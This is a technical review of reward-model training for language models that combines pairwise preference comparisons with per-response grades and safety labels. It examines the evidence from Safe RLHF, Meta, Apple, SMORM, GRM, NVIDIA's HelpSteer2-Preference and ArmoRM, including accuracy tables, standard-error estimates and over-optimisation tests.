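Suppose both responses are unsafe. The comparison loss is 0.13 whether their costs are −1 and −3 or 3 and 1. The two classification terms add up to 4.36 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, so training on them moves both costs above zero, even if the gap between them never changes. This can greatly improve recall without correcting any rankings.

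*Safe RLHF* interprets the safety labels as additional comparisons with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, which always has a cost of zero. An unsafe label means that the real response is more harmful than the imaginary one, and a safe label means that it is less harmful. The Bradley–Terry loss for these comparisons is the same as the classification loss above. Because every prompt uses the same zero point, the labels put costs for different prompts on one scale.

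Meta's model may have reached a higher recall by giving lower rewards to all responses, rather than by getting better at distinguishing safe from unsafe ones. A model that gives every response a negative reward has a recall of 100%. If the rewards of unsafe responses follow a normal distribution, lowering all rewards by 0.69 standard deviations would raise recall from 73.0% to 90.4% without changing any ranking. It would also cause more false alarms. If the rewards of safe responses had the same spread and averaged one standard deviation above zero, the share with negative rewards would rise from 16% to 38%. Touvron and colleagues don't report false alarms in this test, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

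A developer could make such a shift by training on comparisons alone and then using a small set of labelled responses to choose a better threshold. Unlike a single threshold, the classification terms can correct offsets that vary from prompt to prompt, because they train the network to put unsafe responses on the same side of zero for every prompt.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to combining comparisons with safety labels because the comparison term forces a higher cost on one of two responses even when both are harmless. This is correct, but both costs can still be below zero. The combination mainly slows training at the start. If both costs begin at zero, the comparison pushes one cost, c_more, up with a slope of 0.5, and that response's safe label pushes it down equally, so c_more doesn't move at first. The other cost falls because both terms push it down. Once the two costs differ,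 the comparison's push weakens and the label starts to lower c_more too.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* drops the comparisons and trains its cost model only on safe and unsafe labels. The older cost model scores two examples labelled safe, one of them about a jailbreak scene in a book, at 0.80 and 0.70, and wrongly classifies both as unsafe. The new model scores them at 0.05 and 0.35. But it also differs in architecture and training data, so these examples don't show that the comparisons caused the older model's errors.

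*Safe RLHF* trains the same cost model output on both labels and comparisons. Meta's term probably also applied to the output trained on comparisons, since the test measured recall from the reward. Apple's grades instead train separate heads. A harmlessness head can learn to flag harmful responses, but its loss doesn't set the zero point of the preference head. Meta's higher recall is therefore poor evidence that Apple's method would make the reward better at detecting unsafe responses. The small gain in accuracy is more relevant to Apple's method.

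### Apple's claim

Apple wrote in a 2024 report that using single-sided gradings as regularisation "can effectively improve the accuracy of the reward model". The report gives no figure for the improvement, either with this claim or in the appendix that defines the loss, and it doesn't describe the test set or the baseline model. It includes tables of ablations, tests in which developers remove or change one part of a method, for pre-training, for pruning and distillation, and for the adapters that recover quality after compression, but not for the reward model.

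The choice of baseline matters because Apple added both grades and soft labels for preference strength to the usual reward-model loss. To measure the effect of the grades, Apple would need a baseline that also uses soft labels. If the baseline was a plain Bradley–Terry model, part of the gain could come from the soft labels. Apple's wording is also consistent with a gain as small as Meta's 0.8 points, which could matter in practice or be due to chance, depending on the test.

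Apple had better data for this purpose than OpenAI. Each of its comparisons comes with eight grades, whereas OpenAI let annotators skip most of the extra questions most of the time. This could explain why Apple reports a gain and OpenAI doesn't, but so could differences in the models, the tasks or the size of the test sets.

Apple used the gradings again in 2025 but still gave no figure for their effect on accuracy. Their reuse suggests that Apple found them useful, or at least harmless, but it is weak evidence about how much they helped, since a company may keep a working part of its training recipe without retesting it.

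The 2025 report also identifies a possible limit on what grades can add. Apple found that graders tended to disagree about preferences on the same prompts where they struggled to assess how helpful the responses were overall. If this is also true of grades for single qualities, such as truthfulness, the grades will be least reliable on the pairs where the comparisons are noisiest and other information would help the reward model most.

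## Public experiments with joint training

Zhang and colleagues tested joint training in much more detail than the companies did. They name the datasets and baselines they used for their reward model, SMORM, and report scores for its preference head alone. On RewardBench, SMORM averaged 3.5 to 9.3 points higher than a plain Bradley–Terry model. But training with a regulariser that uses no grades achieved most of the same gain, and its published score was higher than SMORM's in one of the four main comparisons.

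### SMORM's loss and its three scores

SMORM adds the squared error of its linear grade heads to the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ × average of Σ_k (ĝ_k − g_k)²,

where g_k is a response's grade on quality k and ĝ_k is the predicted grade. The first average covers the comparisons and the second covers the graded responses. The default value of λ is 1.

The trained model can score a response in three ways.

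| Name | Score | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SMORM-F | Output of the preference head | Whether grades improve the preference head |
| SMORM-L | Mean of the predicted grades | Whether comparisons improve the grade predictions |
| SMORM-M | Mean of the other two scores | Whether the two kinds of output work better together |

SMORM-F is the score that tests grades as an auxiliary regulariser.

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues took comparisons from Unified-Feedback, one of the largest public collections. They combined 400,000 comparisons with UltraFeedback's 240,000 model-graded responses, and 40,000 with HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-graded responses. They trained two small chat models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, on each combination.

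### A regulariser without grades

The most informative baseline is GRM (generalizable reward model). Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* to protect what a language model learned before reward training. A new preference head starts with random weights, so the first updates can damage useful features in the network beneath it. When they trained Gemma 2B on only 8,000 comparisons, its accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, was 65.1%. Freezing the network and training only the head gave 68.8%, and GRM reached 71.9%.

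GRM keeps the language model's original output layer and trains it alongside the preference head. Its loss is

(1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text-generation loss.

In the simplest version, the text-generation loss is −log σ(β log π), where π is the probability the network gives to the whole chosen response and β is 0.1. Any single response of normal length has a very low probability, so log π is far below zero. If log π is −100, the loss is 10 and falls by 0.1 for each unit that log π rises, so the term acts like a tenth of the ordinary text-generation loss. Other versions train the output layer to make the chosen response more probable than the rejected one. None of these versions needs labels beyond the comparisons.

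The table shows the RewardBench averages that Zhang and colleagues report, with the best GRM version in each row.

| Base model and comparisons | Plain model | Best GRM | SMORM-F | Gain over plain | Lead over GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 | +4.6 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 | +6.8 | +1.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 79.8 | +3.5 | +0.3 |
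| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 77.8 | +9.3 | +1.4 |

GRM achieves 72% to 91% of SMORM-F's gain without using grades. Both methods help more with fewer comparisons. In SMORM, this may be because grades provide information that additional comparisons would otherwise supply, but GRM shows the same pattern without grades, so ordinary regularisation could also explain it. The two SMORM settings also use different graded datasets, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the number of comparisons.

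If exactly one of two models is right on 10 to 20% of the pairs in each category, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.7 to 0.9 points. SMORM-F's gains over the plain model are far larger than that, but its leads over GRM are at most about two standard errors. All four comparisons with GRM favour SMORM, but they use the same test pairs, so they are not independent results.

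The last row of the table is also in doubt. Zhang and colleagues credit their baseline figures to Yang and colleagues, whose own table gives higher scores for GRM on Mistral with 40,000 comparisons. The four GRM versions score 77.8, 78.3, 78.4 and 78.6 there, compared with 74.9 to 76.4 in the SMORM table. SMORM-F is 1.4 points ahead of the best GRM score in the SMORM table but 0.8 points behind the best in Yang and colleagues' table. The SMORM table might use an earlier version of the GRM results or scores from new training runs.

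### Which categories improved

The averages hide large differences between categories. Each cell below gives the scores Zhang and colleagues report for the plain model, GRM and SMORM-F, in that order. The GRM version is the one with a linear preference head, to match SMORM's, and the simplest text-generation loss.

| Base model and comparisons | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
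| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 95.5 / 96.1 / 96.1 | 38.0 / 40.1 / 45.5 | 73.8 / 80.3 / 78.8 | 65.3 / 69.3 / 70.9 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 94.7 / 94.7 / 96.1 | 37.5 / 40.8 / 44.1 | 66.2 / 65.4 / 81.1 | 58.4 / 77.0 / 62.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 96.6 / 97.8 / 97.8 | 52.4 / 54.6 / 55.3 | 86.7 / 86.3 / 85.9 | 69.5 / 79.2 / 80.1 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 94.9 / 93.4 / 95.8 | 51.7 / 51.9 / 60.1 | 64.9 / 80.7 / 80.5 | 62.4 / 78.8 / 74.7 |

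SMORM-F scored below the plain model in only one cell, on Safety for Mistral with 400,000 comparisons. The drop from 86.7 to 85.9 is about six pairs, so it could easily be chance. SMORM-F scored below GRM on Safety in three of the four rows and on Reasoning in both rows with 40,000 comparisons, where the gap for Gemma was 14.3 points.

The Chat Hard results are the best evidence that the content of the grades matters. SMORM-F beat GRM there in every row, by 0.7 to 8.2 points. Grades for instruction following or correctness should help a model reject polished answers that miss the question. However, both of Gemma's SMORM-F scores are below 50%, so the model still usually scores the polished answer higher. Weakening a bias towards polish would move such scores towards 50% even if the model learned nothing about correctness. This can't explain Mistral's 60.1%, which is well above chance.

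### One run per model

Zhang and colleagues report one score for each model and don't repeat the training with different random seeds. Their ensemble baseline averages three models trained with different seeds, but they don't report the three individual scores, which would have shown how much results vary between runs.

The two sets of published baselines give a rough idea of how much baseline scores can vary. For a plain Mistral model trained on 40,000 comparisons, Yang and colleagues report an average of 68.2, which is 0.3 points below the figure in the SMORM table. But their Safety score is 74.7, compared with 64.9 in the SMORM table, and their Reasoning score is 57.9, compared with 62.4. SMORM-F's gain on Safety is therefore 15.6 points over the SMORM table's baseline and 5.8 over Yang and colleagues' baseline. For Gemma, the averages also differ by 0.3 points, while the Safety and Reasoning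 scores differ by more than 6 points in opposite directions.

The label-smoothing baseline may also show how much results vary between runs. In both papers, its printed loss has the same reward gap in both terms, which only multiplies the plain loss by 0.8. This is probably a misprint. But if the code matched the formula, the baseline would be almost a repeat of the plain run, because the AdamW optimiser largely ignores the scale of the loss. The baseline's averages differ from the plain ones by as much as 3.9 points, more than any of SMORM-F's leads over GRM.

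Training settings are another possible cause of SMORM's gains. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Zhang and colleagues list half that learning rate for SMORM and don't mention LoRA. Where they copied a baseline instead of training it themselves, these differences in settings could partly explain the difference in accuracy.

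### Testing the size of λ

Zhang and colleagues trained SMORM on 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 with the weight λ set to 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. SMORM-F beat the plain model at the first three values and fell slightly below it at 10. The method therefore seems to tolerate a wide range of weights, although a large enough one harms the preference head.

They scored these runs on RewardBench, which also supplies their main results. If they chose 1 because it scored best, the reported gain could be too high by about one standard error. An error of that size is small compared with the gain over the plain model, but about half the largest lead over GRM.

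Zhang and colleagues used the same four values for GRM's α, and its scores ranged from about 45 to 65, always below the plain model's. They present this as evidence that GRM is unstable, but that range of α is unsuitable for it. Yang and colleagues recommend an α of 0.01, or 0.001 with a linear head. In their formula, an α of 1 removes the comparison loss, and an α of 10 gives it a weight of −9, which would train the model to prefer rejected responses. If Zhang and colleagues kept that formula, poor results at those values were inevitable. Their main RewardBench table also conflicts with the sweep, because three of its four GRM versions beat the plain Gemma model trained on 40,000 comparisons.

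### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

RewardBench mostly tests checkable differences between responses, so accuracy on ordinary preferences is a useful second measure. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma 2B models on held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback and on two sets from other sources, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. SMORM took its grades from HelpSteer2 at both training sizes. The GRM figures below are the ones Yang and colleagues published for the simplest text-generation loss.

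| Training comparisons | Test set | Plain model | GRM | SMORM-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 72.1 | 73.2 | 76.0 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 78.7 | 77.4 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1 | 73.0 | 73.0 |

The result on Unified-Feedback with 400,000 training comparisons is the strongest evidence that grades add something beyond regularisation. SMORM-F scored 3.9 points higher than the plain model and 2.1 points higher than the best published GRM version, which scored 73.9. If SMORM-F was tested on the same 8,000 comparisons that Yang and colleagues used, the standard error of a difference between two models is about half a point or less, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either gap. Differences in training settings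 could still account for part of either gap.

On comparisons from other sources, SMORM-F's advantage over GRM is less consistent. On HHH-Alignment, SMORM-F led after training on 400,000 comparisons but trailed after training on 40,000. The two methods tied on MT-Bench at both sizes. The SMORM paper, however, reports a GRM score of only 75.1 on HHH-Alignment at the smaller size, which puts SMORM-F ahead.

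With 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's grades, SMORM-F reached 72.9% on Unified-Feedback, while the plain model reached 72.1% with 400,000 comparisons. As a rough comparison, adding 20,000 carefully graded responses raised accuracy on this test at least as much as adding 360,000 comparisons. The two options don't cost the same, since several annotators graded each HelpSteer2 response on five qualities. Regularisation also accounts for much of the reduction in comparisons needed, because GRM reached 71.5% with 40,000 comparisons and no grades.

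### Extra labels or extra data

In the main experiments, SMORM is trained on responses that are not in the plain model's training data, so its gain could come from the extra text, the grades attached to it, or both. Zhang and colleagues addressed this with an experiment on Llama 3.2 3B in which the graded responses overlapped with those in the comparisons.

| Comparisons and grades | Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
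|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback for both | Plain | 89.1 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 36.7 | 52.9 |
| UltraFeedback for both | SMORM-F | 88.4 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| Skywork80K, overlapping HelpSteer2 | Plain | 73.4 | 60.5 | 79.8 | 49.6 | 65.8 |
| Skywork80K, overlapping HelpSteer2 | SMORM-F | 80.4 | 62.1 | 80.7 | 55.1 | 69.6 |

In the first test, the researchers combined each response's UltraFeedback grades into one score and used these scores to decide which response won each comparison. The grade loss gives the model the detail that this conversion discards, such as how large the difference was and which qualities caused it. The graded data may also include responses that the comparisons lack. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so if each prompt supplied only one pair, half the graded responses would be missing from the comparisons.

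Reasoning accounts for 3.2 points of the 3.5-point gain in this test, having risen from 36.7% to 49.6%, while Chat and Safety both fell slightly. The plain model had learned something that made it choose the wrong response in most reasoning pairs, and SMORM-F only raised accuracy on those pairs to about chance.

In the second and better test, Zhang and colleagues used Skywork80K, a public set of about 80,000 comparisons, and kept only the HelpSteer2 samples that also appear in it. The plain model and SMORM-F were therefore trained on the same responses, and only SMORM-F was also trained on the human grades. SMORM-F scored higher in all four categories, and its average was 3.8 points higher. This supports the claim that the labels can help even without new text.

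It still doesn't show that the content of the grades caused the gain, because the researchers report no run with shuffled grades. They also didn't test GRM in this setting, which would have shown how far regularisation alone could raise the 65.8.

Both models in this test were also weak for their size. The SMORM paper lists a RewardBench score of 90.9 for a publicly released GRM model, also built on Llama 3.2 3B. That is 21 points above SMORM-F, though it doesn't show that GRM beats SMORM, because the released model may have been trained longer and on more data. Almost any additional training signal might help a model with that much room to improve, so the same grades might add little to a reward model that already scores around 90.

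### When the grade head scores better

Joint training also improves the grade head. Zhang and colleagues compared SMORM-L with a model trained only on grades, using the mean predicted grade as the score for both.

| Base model and comparisons | Grades only | SMORM-L | SMORM-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 50.6 | 63.6 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 80.7 | 79.8 |
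| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 77.8 |

The preference head is clearly the better scorer with Gemma, but with Mistral the mean grade beats it by 0.9 and 2.1 points, even though the mean gives every quality the same weight. A developer who follows Apple and discards the grade heads after training could therefore lose some accuracy. But combining the heads doesn't always improve accuracy. SMORM-M, which combines them, scored 55.6 and 66.8 in the two Llama tests above, below SMORM-F both times.

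### Over-optimisation tests

Preference accuracy doesn't show what happens when a policy searches for responses that score well. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used each reward model as a "proxy" to select responses from Gemma 2B or train on them, then scored the results with a separate "gold" reward model. They take a rising proxy score and a falling gold score as a sign of over-optimisation.

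The gold model is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. In the in-distribution test, the proxies were trained on 20,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. In the out-of-distribution test, they were trained on Skywork80K but still scored responses to Unified-Feedback prompts. In both tests, SMORM's grades came from HelpSteer2.

For best-of-N sampling, the researchers generated up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. To measure how far the selected responses departed from the original policy, they used log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5 when N is 405. For PPO, they trained on 20,000 prompts and removed the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model, which makes over-optimisation more likely.

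In distribution, the plain model's gold score under PPO rose slowly and then declined, GRM's rose quickly and then declined, and SMORM-F's kept rising. As N increased in best-of-N sampling with Gemma-based proxies, the plain model's gold score fell, GRM's levelled off, and SMORM-F's kept rising.

These GRM results are worse than those Yang and colleagues originally reported. Using the same policy and gold model, they found that GRM's gold score rose along with its proxy score in both PPO and best-of-N sampling, and stayed high after they reversed 25% of the training labels. As with the RewardBench scores, part of SMORM's advantage may come from comparing it with a GRM model that performed worse than the published one.

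Out of distribution, the results depended on the base model. With Gemma-based proxies, GRM improved the gold score under PPO but reduced it in best-of-N sampling. ODIN, which separates quality from length, reduced the gold score under PPO and improved it in best-of-N sampling. With Mistral-based proxies, neither the plain model nor GRM showed clear over-optimisation. SMORM still reached higher gold scores than GRM, but without a clear decline in the other models, this does not show that the grades prevent over-optimisation.

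### Why a separate grade model hurt selection

Zhang and colleagues also trained a preference model and a grade model separately with Gemma and averaged their scores. This pair beat GRM and ODIN in the out-of-distribution tests, but did worse in best-of-N sampling than the plain preference model, which must therefore also have beaten GRM and ODIN.

The researchers blame the grade model, which had too little good data to learn from. A short calculation shows how it could spoil the selection. Suppose the preference score has a correlation of 0.5 with the gold score, and the mean grade has a correlation of 0.1. If the two scores vary by the same amount and are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation of their average with the gold score is

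(0.5 + 0.1) / √2 = 0.42.

The average is a worse guide than the preference score alone, so best-of-N will tend to choose worse responses. In this example, including the grade model would help only if its correlation were at least 0.21.

Joint training avoids this problem for SMORM-F, because an inaccurate grade prediction doesn't enter the final score. SMORM-M includes the grade predictions in its average, but performed about as well as SMORM-F in these tests. Including the jointly trained head's grades therefore no longer hurt performance, though it didn't help much either.

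### What the gold model can miss

The gold model is itself a reward model trained on comparisons, so it can share the proxies' mistakes. If the gold model and a proxy both reward confident, well-formatted answers that contain errors, a policy can learn to write more such answers, and both scores will rise. The test then shows no over-optimisation, although readers would find the responses worse.

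A plain Mistral model trained on 400,000 Unified-Feedback comparisons scores 52.4% on Chat Hard, close to guessing. The gold model is from the same model family and was trained on more data from the same collection of preferences. It may do better, but it could still score a polished response highly when the response misses the question.

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues adapted, the gold model also labelled the proxies' 20,000 training comparisons. Such a test measures how well a proxy imitates the gold model, and it leaves out the disagreement and mistakes in human labels unless the researchers add noise deliberately. HelpSteer2's grades, however, came from people, so SMORM's higher gold scores suggest that those grades reflect something the gold model also scores highly.

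Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a second judge to compare how policies trained with SMORM-F, the plain model and GRM responded to 500 Unified-Feedback prompts.

| Training data | SMORM-F wins against plain | SMORM-F wins against GRM |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 75.7% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 65.7% |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so these are clear wins by GPT-4o's judgement. But the prompt's instruction to consider the level of detail could have favoured longer responses. PPO also had no penalty for divergence, so the other policies may have over-optimised badly, which would have made them easier for SMORM-F to beat.

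An analysis of individual qualities has a more serious weakness, because the researchers used SMORM's own grade head to assess the responses. By its grades, a policy trained with the plain model improved only on complexity and verbosity and got worse on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while a policy trained with SMORM-F improved on all five. But this head shares an embedding with the preference head that trained the second policy. If the embedding represents an incorrect response as correct, both heads can make the same mistake, so separate human grades would be much better evidence.

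### Stronger models and later work

Zhang and colleagues also report that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, with RewardBench averages of 89.0 and 88.8. Both scores come from weighted grade predictions. For SMORM, a small additional network trained on comparisons set the weights, so this result doesn't test the preference head. The 0.2-point difference is too small to show that either model is better.

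Their 8-billion-parameter version, built on Llama 3.1 and trained on Skywork80K and HelpSteer2, averaged 90.4. In the same paper, a Skywork reward model of the same size and Llama family scored 93.1 with a single preference output. Grade training is therefore not necessary for a high score. The experiments don't show whether adding it to a model as strong as Skywork's would raise accuracy further, because the two models also differ in training methods.

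SMORM's preference head has little support from newer benchmarks. On RM-Bench, where guessing scores 50%, the Llama 3B version of SMORM-F scored 49.8% when trained on UltraFeedback and 50.9% when trained on HelpSteer2. The paper gives no plain Bradley–Terry result for either training set, so these scores can't show whether SMORM-F improved on that baseline, even slightly. The paper doesn't report results on RewardBench 2, JudgeBench or PPE.

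Zhang and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. All the SMORM results above come from the team that designed the method, so independent runs with repeated seeds and a well-tuned GRM would be especially valuable.

*Robometer* (2026) extends joint training to robotics with a reward model that learns to predict progress, success and preferences from videos of robots. Labels for progress and success describe one attempt at a task, much as a grade describes one response. In an ablation, replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with a head that sees both videos and predicts the preferred one raised reward alignment from 0.862 to 0.948 and rank correlation from 0.325 to 0.655. The ablation kept the other objectives, so it can't show how much the labels for single attempts contribute.

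## Other uses of the same grades

Developers can also use grades without an extra loss term. They can train a model to predict a response's grade and use the prediction as the reward, or train it on grades first and comparisons afterwards. They can also use comparisons to learn how much each grade should count, or treat the response with the higher grade as the winner of a comparison. NVIDIA tested several of these options on one set of responses but didn't train a joint loss.

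### Using the predicted grade as the reward

A regression reward model has a linear output for each grade, and training minimises the squared error of its predictions. The prediction for a single grade serves directly as the reward, but a developer using several grades has to choose weights for adding the predictions up.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained regression and Bradley–Terry models from the same starting point, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The regression models learned HelpSteer2's grades, and the Bradley–Terry models learned the comparisons that the same annotators made. One Bradley–Terry variant used Meta's margin. Another, called scaled Bradley–Terry, multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference:

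loss = −m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" pair therefore counts three times, but the loss doesn't require a minimum gap as the margin does.

The table gives their RewardBench scores. In the last three rows, Bradley–Terry training started from the finished helpfulness regression model.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
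|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five grades | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 92.7 |
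| Helpfulness regression, then margin | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

If exactly one of two models is right on 5% of the pairs in each category, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about half a point. Helpfulness regression beat plain Bradley–Terry by 1.5 points, which is probably a real difference, but its 0.3-point lead over scaled Bradley–Terry could easily be chance. Much of the advantage of grades over plain comparisons seems to come from showing how much better one response is than the other, which an annotator can also record when comparing them, without grading either.

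The result for all five grades is also relevant to auxiliary losses. Wang and colleagues searched about four million weightings of the five predictions for the best RewardBench score. The search included using the helpfulness prediction alone, so the five-grade model's helpfulness output scored at most 92.4, compared with 93.0 for a model trained only on helpfulness. Sharing the embedding with four other grades gave no visible benefit, even though the search favoured the five-grade model. However, the main task here was itself a grade, so the other grades might still help a preference head.

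The regression and Bradley–Terry models did not train on quite the same data. Wang and colleagues dropped about a third of the pairs from the comparisons because annotators disagreed too much or their average preference was close to zero, but the regression models could still learn from the grades for those responses. The regression models also trained for two passes through the data and the Bradley–Terry models for one, because a second pass made the Bradley–Terry models overfit. All the scores are somewhat too high, because each is the best RewardBench score among about twelve checkpoints.

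The starting model mattered more than any of these choices. An earlier NVIDIA model, built by training Llama 3 70B on the same five grades, scored 88.8, 3.6 points below the newer five-grade model. The starting model may also help explain why regression did so much worse in the SMORM experiments, which used much smaller models and an unweighted mean of several grades.

Regression has a practical advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. Its predictions stay close to the annotators' scale, on which 3 means mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every response below 3. By contrast, NVIDIA's best Bradley–Terry model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one.

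### Grades first, comparisons afterwards

The best recipe in the table trains first on ratings and then on comparisons. The second stage starts from the whole regression model, including its output layer. If that model predicts helpfulness of 3.5 for one response and 2.5 for another, the gap of 1 already implies a 73% chance that the first is preferred. Training on comparisons can refine this estimate instead of starting from a random output layer.

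Starting from the regression model raised the scores of the plain, margin and scaled versions by 1.2, 1.5 and 1.0 points. Only the scaled version then scored above the regression model's own 93.0, and its lead of 0.7 points is about one and a half standard errors. Wang and colleagues later found that 42 training prompts shared a run of seven or more words with a RewardBench prompt. Retrained without those prompts, the scaled version scored 93.3, which is 0.3 points above the original regression model, but they don't report a regression model retrained the same way.

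A control experiment suggests that the annotators' comparisons add information beyond the helpfulness grades. When Wang and colleagues ran the second stage on pairs derived from those grades, the model scored 92.9. Three of its four category scores were identical to those of the regression model it started from, and the fourth was 0.2 points lower. Further training on the same information therefore did not improve the scores, whereas training on the actual comparisons may have helped.

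The reverse order did worse, with a model that learned comparisons first and helpfulness grades second scoring 92.2, below regression alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in scale between rewards and grades. A response with a reward of −15 and a grade of 3 starts with a squared error of 324, so the first updates may damage what the model has learned. A developer could avoid this by rescaling the output or replacing the output layer before the second stage. The experiment shows that switching from comparisons to grades without such a change works badly, but it doesn't settle whether grades should generally come first.

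The final 94.1 that NVIDIA reported came from a further step called ExPO, which takes the change that the comparison stage made to the regression model's parameters and multiplies it by 1.52. NVIDIA chose that factor after trying 28 values, so the extra 0.4 points are weak evidence.

Unlike a joint loss, training in sequence has no λ to tune, and its last stage fits only the comparisons, so it can correct a bias that the grades introduced. But the correction may be small. With 6,766 training pairs and 128 pairs per update, the comparison stage had only about 53 updates, so the finished model probably stayed close to the regression model. With a longer second stage, the model could lose what it learned from the grades. A joint loss avoids that by training on the grades throughout, but it pulls the embedding away from the comparisons wherever the two conflict.

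These results support combining grades and comparisons but don't show which way of combining them is best. NVIDIA's data would allow a direct test, because every response has both kinds of label. A developer could train a scaled Bradley–Terry model with a helpfulness head, tune λ on held-out comparisons, and compare it with the model that scored 93.7.

### Learning how much each grade should count

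ArmoRM uses grades to divide the reward into named parts, then learns from comparisons how much weight to give each part. Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model already trained on comparisons, froze the network, and fitted a linear layer on top to predict 19 kinds of grade drawn from eight datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Because the network was frozen, they could save its embeddings and fit the layer by linear regression on a CPU.

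The datasets used different grading scales, so the researchers converted every grade to a number between 0 and 1. They kept similar grades separate when the graders had followed different instructions, and calculated the loss for each response using only the grades it had.

A small network called a gate then takes the prompt's embedding and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the predicted grades. The researchers trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million comparisons from ten datasets and left everything else frozen.

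In the Eiffel Tower example, the gate can change which response wins. On the 0-to-1 scale, response A leads by 0.25 on instruction following and response B leads by 0.75 on truthfulness, so B wins whenever truthfulness has more than a third of the weight of instruction following. A gate can give truthfulness a large weight for a question about history and a small one for a request for a fairy tale, but it can't represent two annotators who weigh the qualities differently for the same prompt.

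Most of the predicted grades rose with verbosity, so a sum with non-negative weights would have favoured long responses. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each grade, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted grade was uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback. This removes the average preference for length, though it may also penalise detail in answers that need it.

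The table compares ArmoRM with the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its network, using the original RewardBench leaderboard's overall score.

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |

ArmoRM gained more than 10 points on both Chat Hard and Reasoning, but lost 0.6 points on the older test sets, which are closer to ordinary human preferences. Its design therefore made it better at detecting mistakes that a person can check, but not at predicting which response people generally like.

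Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit both the grades and the gate, but they report no test that separates them. The million comparisons used to train the gate include sets for mathematics, code and safety, and retraining the original preference head on them might have produced part of the gain. The gate also adds flexibility unrelated to the grades, because ArmoRM can apply a different linear function of the embedding to each prompt, while an ordinary preference head applies the same one to all prompts. Testing a gate that mixes 19 directions learned from comparisons alone would show whether the grades matter.

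ArmoRM's result shows that an embedding trained on comparisons can already contain enough information to predict grades usefully. When it does, an auxiliary grade loss on the same network might help less. The result provides little evidence about grades as a regulariser, because the network is frozen and the grades can't improve its embedding.

There is separate evidence that the right weights depend on context. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. The scientists rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt it. The weights varied slightly by field. An extra point for probability went with 0.27 points more willingness to adopt in social science, compared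 with about 0.33 in biology and medicine. The other three ratings, together with field, seniority and similarity to the scientist's own ideas, explained only about 40% of the variation in willingness to adopt, so even well-chosen weights would leave out much of what determined the scientists' overall judgement.

### Turning grades into comparisons

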